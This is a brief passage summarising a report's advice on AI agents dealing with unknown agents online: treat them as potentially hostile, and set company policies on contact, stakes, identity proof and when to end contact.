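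No shared rules apply on the open internet, and the report advises treating every unknown agent as potentially hostile. A company that deals with such agents should have a written policy on which ones its own agents may contact, how much may be at stake, what proof of identity they must see, and when they must break off contact.
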